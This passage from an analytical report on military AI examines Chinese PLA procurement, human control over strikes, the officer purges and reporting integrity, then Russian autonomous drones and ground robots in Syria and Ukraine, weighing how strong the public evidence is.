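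One request does deal with measurement. The PLA asked for four models for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos), along with three benchmark datasets that it could use to check a supplier's claims. Other researchers will have difficulty looking for more examples because the requests are no longer online and CSET withholds references to individual documents.

CSET's earlier study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, covered 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, according to CSET's summary. The awards show only that the PLA went beyond issuing requests and chose suppliers. CSET could not establish how well the systems worked or whether units adopted them.

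### Who gives the order to fire

The best public evidence for human approval of strikes comes from a manufacturer, the state arms company Norinco. Defense One (2025) describes a PLA exercise with Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System, which used drone data to model the battlefield, track targets, draw up strike plans and pass firing information to the weapons. According to Norinco's video at the Zhuhai Air Show, the system did almost everything autonomously except give the commands to fire.

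As advertised, Norinco's system keeps a human in the loop, but that person relies on the software's model and plan. In its description, Norinco does not specify how long that person has to decide or what the system does if an enemy jams the link.

China Daily describes a video in which more people take part. A drone finds two suspicious objects at sea and goes back for a closer look. With help from a "highly intelligent target identification system", intelligence officers conclude that one of them is the foreign warship they are hunting. A Rocket Force crew then receives the coordinates and opens a cruise missile's firing tube. People take part at each stage, but only the intelligence officers judge what the object is. If the software misidentified a container ship as a warship and the officers accepted the result, a crew that had only the coordinates could not correct the mistake.

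Both videos fit the assurance that people make the decisions, but both were made for an audience. Other displays show even less about human control. The Asia Society (2025) reports that troops in a joint exercise in late 2025 used drone swarms and loitering munitions against simulated targets, but a spectator could not have seen whether the weapons waited for human approval.

The PLA may be looking to Russia for experience. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2026) cites The Economist's report that PLA soldiers trained, including in unmanned warfare, at a military complex near Volgograd used by a Russian army that has fought extensively in Ukraine. The Economist relied on anonymous sources familiar with European intelligence reports, so the claim is plausible but not established.

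### Software in place of weak officers

The CSET researchers think the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because its leaders distrust its officers, an argument they make at greater length in the Foreign Affairs article *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026). They write that China's leaders fear the chain of command will be overmatched in a fast-changing war, and that software that anticipates an enemy's movements could make up for officers' lack of battlefield experience. The PLA may therefore be "tempted" to use such systems as alternatives to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps", and could then misread diplomatic or military signals and make bad decisions.

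The requests for proposals show only that the PLA wants the software, not why. The *Wish List* cites an earlier article by Bresnick, not a request, as evidence of the distrust of officers. Even an army with excellent officers would want help sorting large numbers of satellite images. The United States, Israel and Ukraine also have decision-support systems, and the American officers who use them have far more combat experience than the PLA's.

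It also matters whether the software trains officers or replaces their judgement. An officer may learn something from repeatedly losing the AI wargames that the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) describes, but may learn very little from repeatedly accepting the software's recommendations, and would then need the software even more.

The nearest thing to AI replacing commanders is in the laboratory. Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, which appears to be a repost of another outlet's story, quotes Chinese scientists who built an AI "commander" to stand in for senior officers in large simulations. The researchers' reason for this is that senior officers are too few and too busy to take part in many simulations, not that their ability is in doubt. According to the same account, humans still command at real headquarters.

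The PLA's centralised decision-making may also inhibit its use of decision-support systems, Bresnick writes in an article for CEPA. The German institute SWP notes in *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’* that PLA doctrine prescribes mission command, in which superiors set the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it, but that Xi has concentrated decisions in his own hands. Software that produces a recommendation in ten seconds saves little time if a brigade commander must then wait an hour for permission to act on it.

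Lim objects that *PLA Daily* gives the substitution argument almost no support, so the leadership would be imposing AI on an institution that publicly insists on human commanders. Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper, which weakens this objection, because he could have its editorial line changed if he wanted to prepare officers for replacement by software. He may see no conflict between imposing AI and insisting on human commanders, since a commander who always accepts the software's plan still formally makes the decision.

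### The purges

Commanders, whom *PLA Daily* calls irreplaceable, have been losing their posts. In October 2025 the Party and the PLA expelled nine top generals, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Miao Hua, who had run its political and personnel work. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. This left only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, on the Commission, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*.

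Zhang Shengmin made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim also cites an estimate that only about a fifth of the PLA's key leadership positions have permanent holders and nearly half have temporary ones. An acting commander who hopes for promotion has a strong reason not to overrule software that the leadership favours.

Lim wrote in August 2026 that one meeting of the Party's Central Committee would be enough to refill the Commission, and that Xi apparently found the vacancies acceptable. The committee met in October and raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but he was still the only general on the Commission (Wu, 2026, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*). This favours Lim's view that Xi finds the vacancies acceptable.

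Outsiders do not know why Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were purged. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gives "serious discipline and law violations" as the reason for their expulsion in September. A *PLA Daily* commentary of 23 September adds that they did enormous damage to efforts to build combat capability. Some analysts suspect a quarrel with Xi over how fast the PLA could modernise. None of these explanations involves AI, so the purges are evidence that Xi distrusts his generals, but not that he wants to replace them with AI.

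The leadership is also trying to improve the officer corps directly. Caixin's *China's Military Issues New Rules to Tighten Oversight of Senior Officers* (2026) reports that the Commission issued rules in May 2026 on educating, managing and supervising senior officers. On 3 December Xinhua announced further measures on assessing and promoting officers, which favour loyalty, honesty and real achievements. Leaders would have less reason to make these changes if they expected software to do the officers' work.

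### Fabricated results

At the end of 2025 the Commission revised its disciplinary rules, effective 1 January 2026. According to Lim, it warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* did not give full details of the rules, but said they would help in "eradicating fake combat capabilities", according to The Star's *Chinese military issues new rules to ‘prioritise strict political discipline’* (2025). The Commission presumably prohibited fabrication because it thought some units did it, but the prohibition does not show how many.

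The same revision makes "erroneous political remarks" punishable, so an officer who reports that a favoured project has failed risks having the report treated as political. But an officer who hides the failure now risks punishment for fabrication. Which risk officers fear more will depend on how often inspectors check.

A *PLA Daily* article on "defeat lists" (Yang Yang, Zhou Yiren and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in one Zhejiang detachment of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that also answers to the Commission. The detachment lost an exercise in which jamming cut its command post off from its troops for nearly twenty minutes. A squadron leader, Li Hong, wrote an account of the failure and pinned it to a notice board. One soldier objected that units had mostly dealt with such mistakes internally and had not reported everything to their superiors. Others feared it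 would hurt the unit's chances of winning awards.

The detachment then adopted the practice for all its squadrons. The board grew from six entries to 48 in three months, and by then the unit had crossed off 35 as solved. The article is a success story with a moral, so its ending deserves some doubt, but the newspaper had little reason to invent the earlier concealment. The newspaper attributes the concealment to concern about awards and careers, which are safer to discuss than purges.

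The Zhejiang board shows that honest reports can mislead software too. A program that counts recorded failures would rate the detachment as eight times worse than it was three months earlier, and below a neighbouring unit that recorded nothing.

False reports do more damage when software combines them. Suppose a plan for a landing works only if three brigades each take their beach. Each brigade reports success in 18 of its last 20 exercises, so the software puts each one's chance at 90 per cent and the whole plan's at about 73 per cent. But each brigade actually succeeded in only 12. Even if the exercises were realistic, the true chance is 60 per cent for each brigade and about 22 per cent for all three. A sceptical general might suspect one brigade's figures after visiting it, but the combined figure of 73 per cent does not show which reports it came from.

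Lim, who found no discussion of this danger in *PLA Daily*, considers systems that learn from sensors much less exposed. Engineers can also check one ship's sonar recording against another's. But these systems still depend on honest people to label the recordings correctly and to certify that the finished system works. Corruption could affect certification, since an evaluator who took a bribe could approve a sonar classifier that fails at sea, even if its training data were accurate. In August 2026 the PLA used its procurement website to ask suppliers, evaluation experts and military personnel to report suspected corruption in buying for the Rocket Force, according to ISW. It had made similar requests about the air force in December 2025 and the Cyberspace Force in August 2024.

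### Xi's call for unmanned and intelligent systems

On 30 July 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an intelligent military system. He also asked for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation" and better supervision of major projects, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). The request for testing shows that the engineers' concern has reached Xi, or at least his speechwriters. In the published account, he set no standard for the testing.

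On 4 August Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reported a new "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources. Such a system takes more than five days to build, so it was not built in response to Xi, despite the timing. The push for AI was already under way in April, when a *PLA Daily* commentary urged the PLA to adopt AI faster in response to the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, according to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

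A change in what the PLA buys or how it trains would be better evidence of the call's effect. Prototypes it ordered in August, with deadlines of three to six months, would be due between November and February. An order from Xi does not guarantee results. Wuthnow argued in China Leadership Monitor in February 2026 that the purges also expose Xi's inability to control the military bureaucracy, which had ignored his earlier demands for professionalism.

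### The nuclear statement

In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that final decision, so software could still interpret radar signals, estimate an attack's size and recommend a response. The two leaders set up no inspections, and neither government has published evidence that it changed a procedure as a result.

The agreement may have required no change from China, which has long reserved the authority to launch for its top leadership. A leader who insists on personal control has little reason to give that authority to a machine, so the commitment is credible.

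The purges affect how well human control would work in a crisis. The two people left on the Commission are Xi, whom Lim calls a military amateur, and a specialist in discipline. If warning software mistook a satellite launch for an attack, staff officers could advise them, but the chief of the Joint Staff, who would normally be among the first to question the warning, has been removed.

Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports a broader commitment from March 2026, when the defence ministry's Jiang Bin said that "all relevant weapon systems" must be under human control. An officer approving every shot would satisfy this wording, and an officer watching eighty aircraft on a screen might also satisfy it.

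### The writings against the evidence

"Unobservable" in this table means that public evidence cannot settle the claim.

| Claim in the Chinese writings | Verdict | Evidence from practice |
|---|---|---|
| The commander makes the final decision | Unobservable | In Norinco's video a person gives the command to fire, but no public record covers operational units |
| AI advises the commander | Supported, but incomplete | The PLA asks for planning and forecasting tools, and also for software that controls many aircraft at once |
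| AI cannot replace a commander | Contradicted in simulations, unobservable elsewhere | Researchers reportedly use an AI "commander" when senior officers are unavailable |
| Testing is immature | Unobservable | Xi has called for rigorous testing, but the PLA keeps its trial results secret |
| Data are poor | Supported for officers' reports, unobservable for sensor data | The Commission prohibits fabricated training results, and a unit in Zhejiang admitted incomplete reporting |
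| People decide on nuclear use | Unobservable | Xi has committed China to this, without any means of checking |

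## What Russian forces have done in Syria and Ukraine

Russian practice is easier to study than Chinese practice because Russian forces have used unmanned weapons in Syria and Ukraine, and Ukrainian engineers have taken apart the wreckage of many of them. A Russian account also describes how one ground robot failed.

### The Uran-9

The Uran-9 is a 12-ton tracked robot with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and flamethrower rockets. A crew controls it by radio. In April 2018 A. P. Anisimov, a senior research officer at the defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, told a conference in St Petersburg how the Uran-9 had performed in Syria. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, he concluded that the robot could not do its job, and that Russian combat ground robots in general were not ready for conventional combat.

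The worst fault was the control range. It should have been about three kilometres, according to Task & Purpose, but among low-rise buildings the crew had to stay within 300 to 500 metres of the robot, in reach of the rifles and mortars it was supposed to face for them. Anisimov also counted 19 losses of control, two of which lasted up to an hour and a half. The account gives no operating hours, so it is unclear how often control failed and whether that rate was tolerable.

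C4Defence's *Russia's Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018) gives a different account, quoting an industry source who said that the robot had "demonstrated high performance" in Syria, although engineers were working to extend its range. According to SOFREP, Samuel Bendett doubted that it had seen combat there, because such a debut should have attracted far more attention in Russia. Given Anisimov's figures, some kind of trial almost certainly took place, but it may have been well away from the fighting.

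In January 2019, nine months after Anisimov's talk, the head of Kalashnikov, the robot's manufacturer, announced that the army had accepted the Uran-9. Military Periscope (2019) reported the announcement and also noted the robot's poor trials. In October 2021, General Oleg Salyukov, who commanded the Ground Forces, said that the robot would enter service during 2022, about three years later than Kalashnikov's announcement had implied, and that large-scale tests that year would decide how many to buy (Cranny-Evans, 2021). The ministry had already received five sets of four robots, according to Mönch's *Extensive Trials During ZAPAD-21*.

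Glukhov counts Zapad-2021, an exercise held in September 2021, as a success. The table compares the ministry's and Salyukov's statements about the exercise with Anisimov's findings.

| | Syria, as Anisimov described it | Zapad-2021 | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control range | 300–500 m among low-rise buildings | 1.5 km | Perhaps |
| Loss of control | 17 times for up to a minute, twice for up to 1.5 hours | No figure | Unknown |
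| Finding targets | Up to 2 km, with many false signals | Hit targets at 3–5 km | Unclear |
| Cannon | Six delays and one complete failure | Fired, but no figure for stoppages | Unknown |
| Firing on the move | Impossible, because nothing stabilised the weapons and sights | No figure | Unknown |
| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and springs, frequent repairs | No figure | Unknown |

The longer control range may reflect easier terrain, since radio carries further across a proving ground than between buildings. TASS quotes the ministry as saying that the robots destroyed targets at 3,000 to 5,000 metres with missiles, flamethrowers, cannon and machine guns, but a rifle-calibre machine gun is ineffective at three kilometres. If the sensors could still identify targets only up to two kilometres away, somebody else must have found the more distant ones.

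The Syrian trial was a good test because it exposed a fault that open ground might have hidden. The obvious next step was to repeat it in a similar town while jamming the control link, and count the losses of control again. The Zapad-2021 exercise was an easier test. The army had planned larger tests for 2022, but the invasion of Ukraine began that February.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

The war in Ukraine has been mostly a war of flying drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, examines four cases of Russian developers and systems, all involving aircraft.

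The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio. The defender's jammer is usually close to the target. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 20 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 10,000 times as strongly as the pilot's. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds of the flight, when a person would want to confirm the target or call off the attack.

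Once the link has failed, the operator cannot approve an attack, so a force that requires approval at that moment has to accept a wasted drone. If jammers cut off 70 of every 100 drones before impact, the rule leaves the commander with 30 attacks, and better jammers can reduce that number further. Software that finishes the attack without the operator recovers most of the other 70.

Forces can keep a drone connected to its operator despite jamming. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, though CSIS says it adds weight and reduces range and payload. One reconnaissance drone reportedly uses Starlink satellites. In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on radio and drones, wrote that Russia had begun using long-range Gerbera drones to control smaller attack drones, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru. Jamming therefore creates strong pressure towards autonomy,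 but forces have other options. Autonomy is attractive partly because it is cheap. The computer that Ukrainian investigators keep finding in Russian drones costs a few hundred dollars.

### Machine vision in the last stage

Russian forces began with limited autonomy in the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that civilian engineers designed in garages and that appeared at the front in May 2024. Its operator chooses a target and locks on to it. Software then keeps the drone pointed at the target and continues the attack if its link to the operator fails.

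According to CSIS, this software tracks contrast and movement without identifying the kind of object it is following. It would pursue an ambulance as readily as a tank, so the operator's choice of target still matters a great deal, but the operator can no longer change it during the final approach. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover its last kilometre, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target.

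This limited form of AI is the one Russia has used on a large scale. CSIS reports about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 for the Lancet, a more sophisticated loitering munition. A Molniya costs between $300 and $5,000 depending on its equipment, and a Lancet about $50,000.

The Lancet's autonomy is harder to establish. One operator said that an AI feature called "Ira" "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, reported hits on fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked as if a person were steering. In the attack chain that CSIS describes, a reconnaissance drone finds the target and people at a ground station select it before the Lancet strikes.

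### The V2U

The V2U was the first Russian drone for which there was substantial evidence of greater autonomy. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, first spotted it at an event in Kazan in September 2024 and described it publicly on 9 June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) called it a significant step forward if the Ukrainian reports were true. The drone carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres.

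Early V2Us navigated by comparing the camera's view with stored photographs of the ground, but an operator could take over through a Ukrainian mobile SIM card, according to United24 Media. CSIS reports that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile modems, but that those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication.

In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it and attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the machines, but V2Us recovered weeks later had modems, so an operator may have seen the vehicles and redirected the group. CSIS also suggests that the drones coordinate by recognising markings on each other's wings, but says that this is an inference.

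The drones without modems are much better evidence of autonomous targeting, though a missing modem proves only that nobody could steer the drone. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a modem either. The case also depends on the software, reportedly a trained version of YOLOv5, a common program for finding objects in pictures. CSIS says the V2U does not classify what it sees, which is odd, because YOLOv5 is designed to label objects with names such as "car" or "person".

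How well the V2U does this in combat is unknown. Calibre Defence thinks it could identify armoured vehicles and howitzers, since little else looks like them. But both armies drive to the front in civilian vehicles, and a drone could hardly identify a van as military unless uniformed soldiers were getting in within view of its camera. In September 2025 Ukrainian media reported that V2Us had injured people at a market. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) records the case as an AI incident, but relies on those news reports and adds no investigation of the wreckage.

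### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

The best-documented case began a year later, in May 2026, when Ukraine says Russia started testing autonomous drones against the city of Zaporizhzhia. On 3 July, DSnews, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that AI-guided Molniya drones were attacking the city in large numbers. Beskrestnov said the drones could complete an attack under heavy jamming, according to Novinky's *Rusové v Záporoží hromadně nasadili autonomní drony s AI*.

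On 6 July a Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station. Meduza (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Their small Nvidia computers held unencrypted images of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of object the drones were trained to attack.

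Investigators think that a person programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software was meant to pick out a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there, without reaching a tank.

A person put the victims in danger by choosing to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone's software then controlled the last stage of the attack. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) is therefore only partly right that the drone determined its targets on its own, as are the several headlines that called it fully autonomous. The software seems to have failed at flying the drone, not at recognising the target. Testers who had checked only whether it could recognise a propane tank in photographs would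 have passed it.

Later reports suggest that the technology is spreading. On 12 August the HUR announced that it had found the same type of Nvidia computer in a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, though the computer alone does not show that the missile chooses its targets. In September Beskrestnov said that Russia was using Molniyas loaded with the characteristics of particular buildings and vehicles. The Molfar Intelligence Institute reported in a Ukrainian-language study, apparently published in late November, that a visual navigation module called Susanin guides the Molniya and two newer long-range drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5. Finding a route without satellites is different from choosing a target, and American Tomahawk missiles were already comparing the ground with stored pictures in the 1980s.

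### What is left of human control

With each step, more time passed between the last human decision and the explosion. A pilot can call off an attack until the link fails. An operator who locks a Molniya on to a lorry can't call it off for perhaps the last half a minute. If a V2U without a modem flies 50 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour, nobody can stop it during the 50-minute flight.

All three are consistent with Russia's position at the UN, because under that position the official who assigns the mission is responsible. The ministry's claim that the commander always makes the final decision is true of Zaporizhzhia only if the final decision there was to attack the petrol station. A drone with no receiver also fails to meet Kozyulin's condition that operators must be able to stop a mission in an emergency. Its designers could program limits in advance, such as a time after which it crashes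 harmlessly, but operators cannot stop or redirect it because of something they learn after launch.

The law that Glukhov hoped for is unlikely to close this gap. The government published a draft AI law in March 2026, which would take effect in September 2027 if adopted, but CSIS notes that it explicitly exempts defence and security.

### How good the evidence is

Nearly all the technical detail about these drones comes from Ukraine, which has reasons to make Russian weapons sound alarming. In 2025, for example, a Ukrainian named Klochkov called the MS001, a variant of the Iranian-designed Shahed, "a digital predator" that picks its own targets. According to TechSpot, the wreckage contained a radio modem, so the evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence for the one about Zaporizhzhia. But Ukrainian specialists don't always exaggerate. They told CSIS that the Lancet was probably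 less autonomous than its maker suggested.

Since 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted AI assistance for its Orion drone, as well as a jet that would command a swarm of ten smaller aircraft. Orion wrecks lacked the computing hardware that AI assistance would normally need, and CSIS found no evidence that anyone had fielded the swarm. By August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

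Outsiders have confirmed some of the Ukrainian account. Nvidia identified its product from the New York Times's photographs, and reporters saw two of the drones, though neither was the one that killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the find the best evidence so far that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). In its own study, CSIS says that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, but it bases this on Ukrainian technical analysis, not a second examination of the wreckage. To settle the matter, an independent laboratory would need to run the recovered software and publish what the software selected.

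The Institute for the Study of War is more sceptical. It argues that drones with machine learning still need an operator to identify targets or retrain the model, and generally need some communication. The V2Us and Molniyas without antennas do not need communication, but an operator would still have to retrain a drone that has learned to recognise propane tanks before it could look for something else.

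Russia has very likely used drones that select the final target of an attack without an operator. There is much less evidence that these drones choose what kind of target to attack, or that they do either reliably.

### Testing in combat

Russia tests many of its drones in combat. The Molniya was first built in garages and used at the front, and the state paid for mass production after it worked there. Defence minister Andrei Belousov has praised "garage-level development and assembly". In August 2024 the ministry set up Rubicon, a centre whose staff both fight and teach, so that they can quickly spread a tactic that works in one sector to others.

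Testing in combat quickly shows whether a drone survives jamming, and it addresses the engineers' complaint that peacetime trials are unrealistic. But it favors the drones that destroy the most, and a unit that records the vehicles it destroyed may not record the people it hit by mistake. CSIS says that Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. Combat testing includes nothing like the trials of forbidden actions that Abrosimov proposed.

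Designers also learn little from a drone that transmits nothing and explodes. Unless a second drone films the strike, they may not know whether the first one hit a tank, a wall or a bus. The most informative wrecks, from drones that failed to explode, fall into Ukrainian hands. Russia's reconnaissance version of the V2U lands by parachute and could bring some data back.

Neither side has published how often these drones attack the wrong object. Molfar argues that even a 25 per cent error rate would not matter, because Russia can launch so many. That figure is an assumption, and the argument holds only from the attacker's side. If Russia launches 1,000 drones, 750 correct attacks may well satisfy a commander, but the other 250 warheads would explode on the wrong targets. Because the drones are cheap, the people who launch them can tolerate such errors. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine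 war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely, and this tolerance is one reason to share that worry.

### The journals' forecast after four years of war

Russian specialists writing in 2021 and 2023 expected autonomous combat robots to be 10 to 15 years away. That estimate was far too long for one-way drones. V2U drones without modems were in use by autumn 2025, at most four years after the earlier article and two after the later one.

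The forecast could still prove right for ground robots like the Uran-9, which have to cross ditches and rubble, tell their own infantry from the enemy's, and come back to fight again. A one-way drone flies over most obstacles and only has to work once. The specialists may have been thinking of ground robots, but they did not foresee that a force under pressure would accept a crude machine.

The war has somewhat influenced the professional literature. Bendett reports that a ministry-directed discussion at the ERA research centre in July 2022, five months into the invasion, concentrated on machine vision and pattern recognition. These techniques later appeared in the drones. The most concrete Russian articles on testing AI weapons, by Abrosimov and by Gorsky and colleagues, date from 2024.

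But the journals' later articles on testing give no failure rate for any drone used in Ukraine. In 2018 an officer told an open conference how many times a robot had stopped obeying its crew, but CSIS's case studies cite nothing comparable about the Lancet, the Molniya or the V2U. Bendett found in 2023 that military academics said little in public about the newest AI, and thought the detailed arguments had probably moved to classified settings. To learn about current technical problems, CSIS instead followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, where engineers and volunteers discuss how jamming and missing parts have affected their drones.
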